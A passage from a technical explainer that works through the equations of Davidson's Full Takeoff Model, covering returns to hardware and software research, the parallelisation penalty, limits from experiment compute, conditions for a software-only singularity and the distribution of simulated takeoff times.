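Hardware research could speed itself up, because better chips can run more AI researchers, who design better chips. In the Cobb-Douglas version, with equipment and chip spending held fixed, each doubling comes faster than the last if cognitive work's weight multiplied by the returns is greater than one. That product is 0.7 × 5, or 3.5. The report concludes that the condition holds comfortably, though returns may be lower by the time AGI arrives. It also concludes that the need to print new chips would slow the process.

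Even after production starts, a new design improves only the chips that factories make from then on. Suppose the world's chips have a capacity of 100 units and factories add 50 a year, which matches the report's rough assumption that the stock equals two years of production. If a new design doubles the capacity of each chip, factories add 100 units in the next year instead of 50. The total at the end of that year is 200 instead of 150, so doubling the capacity of new chips makes the world's total only a third larger than it would have been.

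This lag is much shorter than the one in research because the stock of chips equals about two years of production, while the stock of past research equals about twenty years of work. A change in the growth of chip production therefore shows up in installed capacity within a few years. The report finds that tracking the stock of chips makes takeoff only slightly slower.

The model treats the number of chips separately from their quality. It assumes that a latest-generation chip always costs the same, so more money means more chips, and more FLOP per dollar means better chips. In practice, the most advanced chips have probably become more expensive, and some of the growth that the model attributes to larger production is due to better designs. Davidson guessed that correcting this would make little difference overall.

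### What returns to software research

After wake-up, spending on chips grows at about 22% a year and FLOP per dollar initially grows at about 25%, so the capacity of newly produced chips grows at about 47% a year. The installed stock soon grows at a similar rate. If experiments use a constant share of that stock, experiment compute doubles about every eighteen months and grows roughly tenfold over a five-year takeoff, before counting any help from AI. A calculation that holds experiment compute fixed therefore describes a short burst of software progress rather than the whole takeoff the model simulates.

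For software research, more computing capacity also increases both the number of AI researchers and the experiments they can run, while better algorithms increase only the number of AI researchers. If AI does all the cognitive tasks and every use of compute keeps its share, doubling the world's capacity doubles both, so research input doubles whatever the value of rho_E. Doubling the quality of algorithms raises research input by less.

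In the simulation, AI improves the quality of chips much more than it increases their number. A growing share of AI workers goes into chip design, but none are assigned specifically to building chip factories. AI increases the number of chips only by making the whole economy grow faster. If world output grows at 5% a year instead of 3%, spending on chips grows at 24% instead of 22%. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls this conservative, because a world short of chips would probably direct much of its AI labour to making them.

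The ceiling on world output therefore affects software research indirectly. Once cognitive work is abundant in the model, more of it no longer raises world output, and investment in new machines levels off. This limits both chip production and the equipment in chip laboratories. In the model, physical capital takes decades to start doubling every year, and Davidson considers this unrealistically slow. The model ignores AI's contribution to technology outside software and chips, whereas he expects billions of AGIs to design robot factories that could reproduce themselves within a year.

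Epoch's *GATE* (2025), a later model, includes adjustment costs for computing equipment and other capital to represent the difficulty of expanding production quickly.

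## The parallelisation penalty and diminishing returns to research

The FTM applies two discounts when converting a year's research input into better algorithms, one because researchers get in each other's way and one because good ideas become harder to find.

The parallelisation penalty applies to work done at the same time. If a laboratory hires a second team, both teams may try the same idea, or one may have to wait for the other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Diminishing returns, which economists call "fishing out", apply over time. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work however few people are looking for them. Cutting staff removes some of the parallelisation penalty immediately, but it doesn't replace the easy ideas a laboratory has already used.

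### From a year's research to better algorithms

The penalty is an exponent, lambda, on the year's research input, R:

effective research in a year = R^lambda

At lambda = 1 there is no penalty, and at lambda = 0 extra effort adds nothing. At lambda = 0.7, doubling the effort gives 1.6 times the effective research, and ten times the effort gives 5 times. At that value, a hundred researchers working for one year achieve half as much as ten researchers working for ten years.

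The model adds each year's effective research to a running total, Q, and algorithm quality depends on that total:

algorithm quality = (Q / Q in 2020)^r

The exponent r, called the software returns, is the number of times algorithm quality doubles each time Q doubles. Each doubling of quality therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, according to a footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report*. At Davidson's best guess of 1.25 for r, that factor is 1.74, and the tenth doubling takes nearly 150 times as much research as the first. In hardware research, where the returns are about five, the factor is only 1.15.

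Past data cannot separate the two exponents if effort has grown steadily. Suppose effort grows by 20% a year. Effective research then grows by lambda × 20%, and algorithm quality by r × lambda × 20%. If quality grows by 25% a year, r × lambda is 1.25, but many pairs of values would give that product. The *Takeoff speeds report* makes this point in another footnote. Davidson estimated the returns without a penalty, so his 1.25 already includes the penalty's effect on past progress. With a lambda of 0.7, r must be 1.79 to fit the same history. Keeping r at 1.25 would count the penalty twice and lower the product to 0.875.

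The next table shows the factors by which algorithm quality rises if effort has grown by 20% a year for a long time, then jumps tenfold and stays there. Both versions have the same rate of progress before the jump.

| Year after the jump | No penalty (lambda = 1, r = 1.25) | With a penalty (lambda = 0.7, r = 1.79) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
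| 5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| All five years | 20 | 15 |

The penalty slows progress most in the first year. After that, progress is slightly faster with the penalty than without it, because researchers have used up fewer of the easy ideas. So only the product of r and lambda matters in the long run if effort grows steadily, but lambda matters separately if effort surges. Automation could cause such a surge, which helps explain why the penalty is one of the more influential settings in the simulation.

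### Whether the penalty covers experiments

The formulas with lambda in the *Takeoff speeds report* raise either human labour or AI labour to the power lambda. They have no separate term for experiments, so it is unclear what lambda would apply to if experiments were a separate input. Davidson's summary describes lambda with the question "If I double research efforts, how much faster is R&D progress?", which suggests that it applies to all research input, including experiments. One could also apply it to cognitive input alone, on the grounds that the duplication and waiting happen among the researchers.

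The choice makes little difference to small changes and a large difference to big ones. With a weight of 0.3 on experiments and a rho_E of −0.5, a year's effective research rises by these factors:

| Change in inputs | Penalty on all research input | Penalty on cognitive input only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the cognitive input, same experiment compute | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 times the cognitive input, same experiment compute | 4.9 | 7.6 |
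| 10 times both | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Experiments can also duplicate each other, and some have to wait for the results of others, so there is a case for including them.

### How Davidson arrived at 1.25

Davidson estimated software returns by dividing the growth in algorithm quality by the growth in research spending. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that both figures were weak estimates.

To estimate spending, Davidson used a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted authors on machine-learning papers and weighted them by the average pay of scientists in their countries. After Davidson's correction for inflation, research effort from 2012 to 2020 grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. He suspected that all three figures were too high, because counting authors is a poor way to count full-time researchers and many of the new authors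 were probably young and less productive than their country's average salary implies.

For algorithm quality, he used an OpenAI study of image recognition. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a program from 2012, had halved every 16 months, so algorithm quality grew by 52% a year. Dividing 52% by the 20% for computer vision gives about 2.5.

Davidson then halved this to 1.25, following Cotra, who had assumed that algorithms for training AGI would take two to three years to double in quality. She reasoned that researchers working on ImageNet, the collection of photographs used in that test, get quick and clear feedback, which they would not have when training something nobody had built before. Davidson added that people probably measure progress where it is fastest. But he also said that progress towards AGI could be faster than progress on ImageNet, because some improvements save more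 computation in large training runs than in small ones.

The numbers are only roughly consistent. A doubling time of 2.5 years is growth of 28% a year, and dividing that by 20% gives 1.4. The discrepancy is small next to the range of 0.8 to 5 that Davidson allowed for the returns. Besiroglu's figures also describe yearly effort, while the formula uses the growth of cumulative effort. If effort grew more slowly before 2012, cumulative effort grew by less than 20% a year, and the returns were higher than 1.4.

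After wake-up, spending grows at 25% a year, so returns of 1.25 make algorithm quality grow by 31% a year and double every 2.2 years. With returns of 2.5, it would grow by about 62% a year and double in a little over a year. Human investment alone would then cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in a little over six years instead of eight. Davidson estimated that a less cautious assumption about software progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years and make takeoff faster. He regarded the 2.5-year doubling time as conservative because most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. When he discusses what happens after AGI, he writes that AI software is already doubling roughly every year. At 20% growth in effort, a one-year doubling time would mean returns of about 3.5.

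### Returns above and below one

The size of the returns matters most when AI does all the research. Suppose 1,000 AGIs run on a fixed stock of chips, with no parallelisation penalty and no limit from experiments, and in one year they double the total amount of research ever done. At r = 1.25, the algorithms become 2.4 times as efficient, so the same chips can run about 2,400 AGIs. Doubling the total again takes twice as much research, but the larger workforce can do it in about ten months. At r = 0.8, the chips could run only about 1,700 AGIs, and the second doubling would take about 14 months.

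Progress therefore speeds up if the returns are above one and slows down if they are below. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls the first case a software singularity and the second a software fizzle. With a penalty, progress speeds up if r × lambda is above one. The historical data measure that product, so allowing for a penalty does not change the conclusion. Davidson expected the returns to fall as algorithms improve, so even a software singularity would end.

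Davidson's best guess of 1.25 is not far above the threshold of one. His Monte Carlo analysis reran the model 10,000 times with randomly chosen settings. He drew half the values from between the conservative setting and the best guess, and half from between the best guess and the aggressive setting, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. For a range of 0.8 to 5, this puts a quarter of the draws below one, before he adjusted for correlations and discarded implausible combinations. Epoch AI's instructions for the code describe the three settings slightly differently, as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of a distribution.

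### Estimates from 2024

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested several ways of measuring research returns. They start from a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

growth rate of A = theta × A^(−beta) × I^lambda

A is the quality of the technology, I is research effort, lambda is again the parallelisation penalty and theta is a constant. The larger beta is, the faster ideas become harder to find. The paper defines the returns as lambda divided by beta. In Davidson's notation this is r × lambda, so it can be compared directly with his 1.25.

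The simplest method is to divide one growth rate by the other, and the paper cites Davidson's report as an example. This works well if both quantities grow exponentially, but it can give very inaccurate results if they do not and lambda is small. The alternative, which needs a lot of data, is to add random variation to Jones's law and find the values of beta and lambda that make the observed history most probable.

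The authors had enough data for only one software project, the chess program Stockfish, whose developers publish each version's Elo rating and the number of tests they run each day. The authors estimated returns of 0.825 from 255 observations, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the 55% growth rate of efficiency by the 23% growth rate of tests would have given 2.4, almost three times as much. The data are not strong enough to rule out returns of one or more.

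For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They used Bayesian inference, starting with a range of possible returns from about 0.03 to 37 and narrowing it with that one observation. They measured research effort by counting the people who had written papers on each subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Returns from dividing growth rates | Median estimate | 90% range |
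|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (practice needed to learn Atari games) | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold) | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

All four medians are above one, but SAT solvers are the only case where the whole range is above one. The simple division gives a result close to the median for computer vision, so the threefold error for Stockfish does not justify dividing Davidson's figure by three.

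The estimate for computer vision supports Davidson's 1.25 less than it appears to, because the two figures rest on very different growth rates. A nine-month doubling time is growth of 92% a year, against the 52% he started from, and returns of 1.45 imply that the number of authors grew by about 64% a year, against his 20% for research effort. Dividing the 92% by his 20% would give returns of 4.6. Erdil and colleagues warn that the estimate can depend heavily on what is counted as research effort, especially in a young field, where a narrow count starts from a low base and grows much faster than a broad one. They had too little data to show which count was right.

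Their warning about missing inputs applies to the FTM. Counting only researchers leaves out the growth in experiment compute, which may have caused part of the progress. Suppose, for illustration, that experiment compute grew by 60% a year and the number of researchers by 20%. With a weight of 0.3 on experiments, research input grew by 32% a year, so returns estimated at 1.25 from the number of researchers alone would really be about 0.8. The missing input could by itself move the estimate across the threshold.

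The paper's estimates of lambda are even less certain. The medians for the four fields are all above 1, which would mean no penalty, but the 90% range for computer vision runs from 0.3 to 6. When effort and quality both grow exponentially, the data determine only the ratio of lambda to beta. The paper shows how severe this problem can be using 67 years of data on American productivity. Research effort and productivity rose so closely together that the data are worth only about three independent observations for separating the two exponents. The fit could not rule out a lambda of zero, which would mean that the measured effort had no effect on productivity.

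Stockfish is again the exception, with a lambda of 0.39 and a standard error of 0.08. At that value, ten times the effort gives only about 2.5 times the yearly progress. Effort here means the number of tests, which are computational experiments, so this is some evidence that a penalty applies to experiments as well as to people. The evidence comes from one chess program, though, and causation could run the other way if the developers ran more tests when they had promising ideas.

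### Copied workers and faster workers

The penalty considerably reduces how much a huge AI workforce could do. In an example in the *Takeoff speeds report*, 20,000 good researchers double algorithm quality every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time of AGI, diminishing returns have raised the work needed for a doubling to 4 million researcher-years. Simple division suggests that 100 million AGIs would finish this in about two weeks, but Davidson puts it at about a month.

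The division assumes that 100 million workers achieve 5,000 times as much as 20,000. At a lambda of 0.7, they achieve about 390 times as much. The penalty would also have slowed earlier research, leaving more easy ideas unused. With both effects, the doubling takes about seven weeks. At the lambda of 0.39 estimated for Stockfish, it takes about five months. None of these figures include delays from experiments.

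None of the records of software research includes a sudden 5,000-fold rise in effort, and a penalty measured on people may be too harsh for AI systems. When a research field grows quickly, the newcomers may be less productive than the people already there, which can look like a parallelisation penalty in the data. Copies of one AI system would all be equally productive. Davidson also expected AGIs to coordinate better than people. However, identical systems given the same problem may come up with the same ideas, and so duplicate more work than a mixed group of people would.

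AI workers could also be faster instead of more numerous, and the penalty does not apply to speed. At a lambda of 0.7, it would take 27 researchers at normal speed to match one who thinks ten times as fast, so each unit of the fast researcher's work is worth 2.7 units of theirs. If an AI system thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, the speed Christiano and Shulman had in mind, each unit of its work is worth about 19 units of human work. Davidson's allowance of ten for faster thinking corresponds to about 200 times human speed. Speed is more valuable when the penalty is harsher. At a lambda of 0.39, a tenfold increase in speed makes each unit of work worth about 36 times as much.

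These gains depend on the rest of the research speeding up too. A four-month training run still takes four months if the researcher waiting for it thinks a thousand times faster, and Davidson lists the need to repeat such runs among the things that could hold back progress after AGI. The research-input equation includes the amount of computation available for experiments in a year but not how long each experiment takes, so it doesn't discount the gain from faster thinking when each idea depends on the result of the last test.

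## Whether experiment compute caps automated research in the equations

If rho_E is below zero, experiment compute caps research. With a fixed stock of chips, even unlimited thinking can't raise research input beyond some multiple of its starting value. That multiple could be 2, or it could be 10 billion, depending on two parameters whose values Davidson could only guess. A shortage of experiments also slows research long before research input nears the cap.

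### The ceiling

The formula is the one for the bakery, with experiments in place of ovens:

highest possible R = s^(1/rho_E) × E

With experiment compute at its starting level (E = 1), the ceilings are:

| Weight on experiments, s | rho_E = −1 | rho_E = −0.5 | rho_E = −0.25 | rho_E = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 10 billion |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 11 | 123 | 170,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 1,024 |

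Davidson's summary gives no ceiling for software research, but his other guesses can be used to calculate one. Combining his weight of 0.3 for hardware research with his rho of −0.5 for cognitive tasks gives a ceiling of 11. Using the hardware values for both weight and rho gives 100. In the worked equations of the *Takeoff speeds report*, experiments have no weight in software research, so there is no ceiling. The rest of this section keeps the illustrative weight of 0.3 and varies rho_E.

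How soon the ceiling limits research also depends on rho_E. For research input to reach half its ceiling, cognitive input must rise 32-fold at −0.5, about 23,000-fold at −0.25, and more than a million billion-fold at −0.1. In Davidson's example, 100 million AGIs take over the work of 20,000 people, a 5,000-fold increase in cognitive input. With experiment compute unchanged, that would raise research input to 10.4 out of a possible 11.1 at −0.5, but only to 169 out of 170,000 at −0.1, where the ceiling is too far away to matter.

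### Drag below the ceiling

Even if the ceiling is out of reach or doesn't exist, research can still lose most of the benefit of extra thinking. At rho_E = 0, multiplying cognitive input by 1,000 multiplies research input by only about 126 (1,000^0.7).

| rho_E | Research input with 10 times the cognitive input | With 1,000 times | With 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 126 | 16,000 | none |
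| −0.1 | 4.7 | 73 | 1,700 | 170,000 |
| −0.25 | 4.3 | 31 | 93 | 123 |
| −0.5 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 11.1 |

Whether compute is a bottleneck makes a large difference in one scenario from the *Takeoff speeds report*, in which AI goes within days from performing less than 20% of the tasks in software research to performing all of them. Davidson thought that if compute were not a bottleneck, progress might then run a thousand times faster, so that algorithms double in quality in less than a day instead of every two years. He considered such a jump unlikely and put the probability of any substantial discontinuity around human-level AI at about 6%.

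That condition matters a lot. If cognitive input rises a thousandfold and experiment compute stays the same, the first doubling takes about six days at rho_E = 0, three and a half weeks at −0.25 and two and a half months at −0.5. Even two and a half months is much shorter than two years, but it would give people time to notice what was happening.

### When progress keeps speeding up

Without experiments, software progress speeds itself up if r × lambda is above one. To add experiments, suppose AI does all the cognitive tasks, physical compute and its division among uses are fixed, and rho_E is zero. Let A be algorithm quality and Q the running total of effective research, both starting at 1.

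1. Better algorithms let the same chips do more cognitive work, so C = A.
2. Research input is therefore R = A^(1 − s).
3. After the parallelisation penalty, a year's effective research is A^(lambda × (1 − s)).
4. Since A = Q^r, each year adds Q^(r × lambda × (1 − s)) to Q, up to a constant.

If that last exponent is exactly one, Q grows by the same percentage every year. If it is larger, the percentage keeps rising, and the formula reaches infinity in a finite time. So progress at fixed physical compute speeds up if

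r × lambda × (1 − s) > 1

This condition has the same form as the one for hardware research, with the weight on experiments replacing the weight on capital. The condition is the same whether the penalty applies to all research input or only to thinking.

Davidson's best guess of 1.25 already includes the penalty, so it stands for r × lambda. With s = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.875 and progress slows down. Progress would speed up if experiments had no weight, but any weight above 0.2 slows it down. Davidson calculated 2.5 from image recognition and then halved it. Without the halving, the left-hand side would be 1.75 at s = 0.3, and progress would speed up for any weight below 0.6.

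The estimate of 1.25 also leaves out any past growth in experiment compute. Including it gives a condition in terms of growth rates. In the past, algorithm quality must have grown faster than

growth of researchers + s/(1 − s) × growth of experiment compute

In the earlier illustration, with 20% for researchers, 60% for experiment compute and s = 0.3, algorithms need to have improved by more than 46% a year. The 52% measured on image recognition is slightly above this threshold, and a doubling every year, or 69%, is well above it. Davidson's assumed rate for AGI, a doubling every two and a half years, or 28%, is below it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes a similar comparison and finds that software improvement probably outpaces the growth in the research effort behind it.

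### How much the threshold matters

Progress that falls short of the threshold can still be fast. With r × lambda at 1.25, s at 0.3 and rho_E at zero, each doubling of algorithm quality takes only 7% longer than the one before. Without any limit from experiments, each doubling would take 13% less time than the one before. The first case is a "fizzle" and the second a "singularity", but they look much alike for the first few doublings.

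Suppose the first doubling takes one month. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, then take the following times, assuming no parallelisation penalty and constant returns:

| Limit from experiments | Returns of 1.25 | Returns of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 3 months |
| rho_E = 0 | 14 months | 5 months |
| rho_E = −0.25 | 27 months | 6 months |
| rho_E = −0.5 | 56 months | 10 months |

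Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a later model that also holds experiment compute constant and makes cognitive labour proportional to the level of software. It has separate parameters for the initial speed-up and for the returns. The distinction is useful because a large initial speed-up followed by gently slowing progress could produce more change in a year than a small one followed by accelerating progress.

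When rho_E is below zero, acceleration at fixed compute always ends, because the Baumol effect steadily reduces thinking's share of the total from its initial 0.7. Progress starts to slow once that share drops below 1/(r × lambda). With r × lambda at 2.5, the slowdown begins once algorithms are 12 times as good as at the start if rho_E is −0.5, 150 times as good if it is −0.25, and about 280,000 times as good if it is −0.1. With r × lambda at 1.25, progress slows from the beginning.

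The starting share of cognitive input should be its share when AI takes over the research. If cognitive input has grown tenfold relative to experiments by then, and rho_E is −0.5, the share is 42% instead of 70%. Even returns of 2.5 would then barely meet the condition.

The FTM also lowers software returns as algorithms approach a physical limit, in the same way as for hardware. Suppose r × lambda starts at 2.5 and rho_E is zero. If experiments have no weight, acceleration ends no later than 60% of the way to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude. If they have a weight of 0.3, it ends no later than 43% of the way.

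### What growing hardware changes

In the full simulation, the stock of chips keeps growing, and the ceiling rises with it. More chips also run more AI workers, so when rho_E is zero and each use of compute keeps its share, research input is

R = A^(1 − s) × E

If chip capacity grows steadily, software progress need not fade even below the threshold. With r × lambda at 1.25 and s at 0.3, algorithm quality eventually grows ten times as fast as chip capacity. If chip capacity grew 47% a year, as expected after wake-up, algorithm quality would eventually double about every eight weeks, though it would take several years to get near that pace. The factor of ten is so large because r × lambda × (1 − s) is 0.875, close to the threshold of one. If s, the weight on experiments, were 0.5, the factor would be 3.3.

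If rho_E is below zero, thinking becomes so abundant that research input eventually grows only as fast as experiment compute, and algorithm quality grows at r × lambda times that rate. With the same figures, this is 59% a year, or a doubling every 14 months. The long-run rate is the same whether rho_E is −0.5 or −0.1, but at −0.1 software could improve enormously before settling at it.

These calculations assume steady hardware growth, but in the FTM, hardware growth accelerates as AI automates chip research. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, software can then accelerate too, even if it could not do so alone. A footnote adds that software and hardware together could sustain acceleration even when neither meets the condition for sustaining it alone.

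### Davidson's case for a software-only singularity

Davidson argued in 2023 that a software-only singularity was more likely than not once AI could do all cognitive tasks. He expected the acceleration to last until AI's total cognitive output had risen by several orders of magnitude.

Davidson started from the pace of progress at the time, with algorithms doubling in quality about once a year. By the time someone had trained AGI, there would be enough compute to raise the cognitive work in software research more than tenfold. AGIs would also work faster and for longer hours than people, and outperform them in some areas. Davidson concluded that the first doubling after AGI would probably take a month or less. He expected later doublings to take even less time because he thought the returns would probably exceed one.

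The claim about the first month holds up fairly well. Shortening a doubling from a year to a month requires 12 times the research input. With experiment compute fixed, this takes 35 times the cognitive input at rho_E = 0 and 76 times at −0.25, both far below the 5,000-fold increase in Davidson's example. At −0.5, research input can rise at most 11-fold, which is slightly too little, but a doubling could still take as little as 33 days. Adding a parallelisation penalty (lambda = 0.7) at rho_E = −0.5 raises the shortest possible time to about 2.2 months. A tenfold increase in cognitive input wouldn't be enough for a one-month doubling at any of these settings.

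Continued acceleration is harder to establish. At the FTM's best-guess returns of 1.25, progress doesn't keep accelerating if experiments have a weight above 0.2. But Davidson begins his argument with a yearly doubling, which implies returns of about 3.5, and 3.5 × 0.7 is 2.45, well above the threshold. So the argument depends on the faster pace, while the simulation uses the slower one for AGI.

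Even with returns of 3.5, the singularity might be short. With rho_E = −0.5, progress would start to slow once algorithms were 34 times as good, and with rho_E = −0.25, once they were about 1,200 times as good. Only the second figure comes close to "several orders of magnitude". Both would be lower if growth in experiment compute explains part of the past progress. Davidson's conclusion therefore needs high returns together with either a small weight on experiments or a rho_E close to zero. The equations allow this combination, but "more likely than not" is a judgement about those parameter values, and it cannot be derived from the equations.

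In the *Takeoff speeds report*, such a singularity requires each doubling to be only slightly faster than the last, and Davidson writes that it would take extreme assumptions for each to be twice as fast. In the equation, with no penalty and no limit from experiments, each doubling would take half as long as the last only if the returns were infinite. With a weight of 0.3 on experiments and rho_E at zero, each doubling takes at least 62% as long as the one before, however high the returns. But a singularity could turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability, because the first developer of AGI might improve its software by several orders of magnitude before a rival caught up.

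### Costly experiments and long training runs

Davidson listed several things that could go wrong with his argument:

- Further software progress might have become much harder by the time AGI arrived.
- If training AGI took less than about 1e28 FLOP, there might be too little compute to run enough copies.
- Researchers might have to wait for expensive experiments or repeat training runs lasting several months.

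He still expected superintelligence, AI that very significantly surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks, within a year of AGI.

The equations can partly test this. Suppose the first doubling takes a month, r × lambda is 1.25, s is 0.3 and there is no parallelisation penalty. After a year with no new chips, algorithms would be about 500 times as good if rho_E is 0 and about 77 times as good if it is −0.5. The 77-fold improvement is a smaller gain in effective compute than the 300-fold step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Whether it would turn AGI into superintelligence depends on how quickly abilities grow with effective compute beyond the human level, which the FTM does not estimate.

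Long training runs are a different kind of obstacle because they delay the feedback. The assumption that better software can run on existing chips immediately is reasonable if the improvement lets a trained system run on less compute. But a better training method doesn't help the AI researchers until someone uses it to train a new system.

Suppose every improvement has to wait for a training run, each run takes four months, and each new system uses only the ideas available when its run began. Suppose also that returns are 1.25, experiments impose no limit, and the starting pace would make algorithms twice as good in the first month if improvements reached the AI workers at once. Algorithms would then be 26 times as good after one year. A thousandfold improvement would take about two years, instead of six months without the wait for training.

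This example is probably harsher than reality. Developers could shorten the training run with better algorithms, since one that is twice as efficient can train the same system in half the time. They could also update an existing system instead of starting again. Even so, the delay can matter as much as the shortage of compute, and Forethought treats the two as separate obstacles. Lowering rho_E would represent the delay poorly, because a training delay holds back progress even when compute for experiments is plentiful.

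### What a single quantity leaves out

Experiment compute in the FTM is a total, so a thousand small experiments count the same as one large experiment if they use the same number of operations. Under the same condition, a test that takes a day on many chips counts the same as one that takes a year on a few.

Suppose each of a researcher's experiments builds on the previous one. The researcher spends two weeks designing an experiment, writing the code and analysing the results, and the experiment runs for another two weeks. If AI does the researcher's part a thousand times faster, the cycle shrinks from four weeks to just over two. Even a faster AI could complete only about 26 cycles a year in sequence, compared with 13 before. Extra AI workers could start other lines of research at the same time, but they would need more compute and would be subject to the parallelisation penalty. They could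 also use the waiting time to choose the next experiment more carefully, which might reduce the number of cycles needed.

Another simulation of takeoff represents experiments individually. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own design, programming, running and analysis times and expected gain in algorithmic efficiency. In such a model, programming can get faster while running time stays the same. In the FTM's equation, faster programming and more programmers both simply raise cognitive input.

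The total also hides a minimum useful size. Some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, so a test on a tiny model may reveal little about them. If a useful test needs at least 1% of the compute in the largest training run, the number of tests that researchers can afford is

number of tests = 100 × experiment compute / compute in the largest training run

If the compute available for experiments and the compute each test requires both grow tenfold, the equation for research input counts ten times as much experimentation, but researchers can run no more tests than before.

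After wake-up, the number of tests researchers could run at 1% of the size of the largest training run would fall. The largest run's share of the world's chips roughly triples each year, so if experiments keep a constant share, the number of these tests drops by about two-thirds a year, however fast the total stock of chips grows. Davidson allowed for the largest run's share to rise by one or two orders of magnitude from 2030. After that rise, researchers could run only a tenth to a hundredth as many of these tests, even though the FTM's measure of experiment compute would be rising over the same period. How much the drop would slow research depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones, and the model has no parameter for that.

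## Which settings produce a fast takeoff in the simulations

In the full simulation, chips, spending, algorithms and automation all change at the same time, so an equation for software research alone cannot give a takeoff time. Davidson published the result of one run at his best-guess settings and the distribution of results from 10,000 runs with randomly drawn settings.

### From twelve years to three

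Davidson first considers a world that invests in AI but never uses it to speed up research or production. In his simple calculation, which gave a takeoff of eight years, the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first, and by about 0.4 once it can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. The FTM includes some bottlenecks that this calculation ignores, and it gives about 12 years with human investment alone. When AI does part of the work, takeoff takes about five years.

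| Calculation | Takeoff time |
|---|---|
| Simple division, human investment only | 8 years |
| FTM, human investment only | about 12 years |
| FTM with automation, best-guess settings | about 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 FTM runs | 2.9 years |

The median takeoff is shorter than five years for two reasons. The typical gap in the random runs is 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of four, which shortens takeoff to about four years. In some runs, AI research is also much easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which removes roughly another year.

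### How Davidson drew the settings

For most parameters, including software returns, Davidson drew half the values from above the best guess and half from below. For the AGI training requirement, he instead used Cotra's distribution, with his usual tenfold increase, and cut from 10% to 4% the probability that AGI needs more computation than evolution used.

Davidson also linked some of the draws, so that if investment grows quickly in one area of AI, it usually grows quickly in the others. A low training requirement tends to come with a small gap and fast-growing investment. He thinks he made these links too strong, which would exaggerate both the fastest and the slowest results. But no draw can fall outside the range between the conservative and aggressive settings.

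Finally, Davidson redrew any combination implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research. For example, if AGI needs 1e30 FLOP and the gap is six orders of magnitude, AI trained with 1e24 FLOP could do 20% of cognitive tasks, but developers had already passed that training size by 2022. In such cases he kept the training requirement and redrew the other settings, because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for the limits of existing AI. This keeps low training requirements but often removes wide gaps, so the typical gap shrinks.

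Davidson's median estimate of the compute requirement, about 1e36 FLOP, is higher than some other people's, so he repeated the analysis with a distribution centred on 1e31 FLOP. The table gives takeoff times in years for tasks in the general economy and for tasks in software and hardware research.

| Percentile | Economy, median 1e36 | Economy, median 1e31 | Research, median 1e36 | Research, median 1e31 |
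|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 6.1 | 14.6 | 9.1 |
| 99% | 28 | 20 | 30.7 | 24.2 |

Lowering the requirement shortens the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7 and moves the median date of full automation from 2043 to 2034. All the takeoff times exclude runs in which full automation comes after 2100. These make up at least a tenth of the runs with the higher requirement, so the slow end of the distribution is incomplete.

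Davidson's summary gives the 90th percentile as 12.5 years in the table and about 11 in the text. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the model's website, gives different results, with a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median AGI date of 2045, and doesn't explain the difference. The model changed during development, so a comparison between two settings should use the same version for both.

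### Takeoffs of under a year

Judging by the percentiles, takeoff lasts less than a year in roughly 15% of the runs with the higher training requirement and just under 30% of those with the lower one. Davidson attributes these fast takeoffs mostly to a small gap combined with plenty of room to enlarge the biggest training run, and to AI having already largely automated research when the gap begins.

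A wider gap requires faster growth to cross in the same time. To cross four orders of magnitude in a year, the largest training run has to grow at eight times the average rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year that Davidson expected from human investment. Crossing one order of magnitude in a year requires only about 1.4 times the initial rate of 0.7.

A developer can also cross a small gap by using more of the chips that already exist. If the largest run uses a thousandth of the world's computing capacity, one company or government could in principle make it ten times larger without anyone building a new factory. Davidson writes that he expects this share to triple each year. But the rate he gives, 72%, is closer to a doubling under the continuous compounding he uses elsewhere, and it fits his figure of 0.7 orders a year better. The share has the most room to grow if AGI is easy to train,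 because it is then still small when takeoff begins.

Takeoff is also faster if AI does most AI research before it can do 20% of tasks in the economy, because cognitive input rises steeply with the automated share. When Davidson measures takeoff by the share of research tasks instead of tasks in the economy, it lasts less than a year in only a little over 1% of the runs. So in most of the runs where takeoff lasts less than a year by the economic measure, a good part of the acceleration happens before AI can do 20% of tasks in the economy.

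The simulations become much faster near the end. The next table gives the median doubling times, in years, at different points before full automation.

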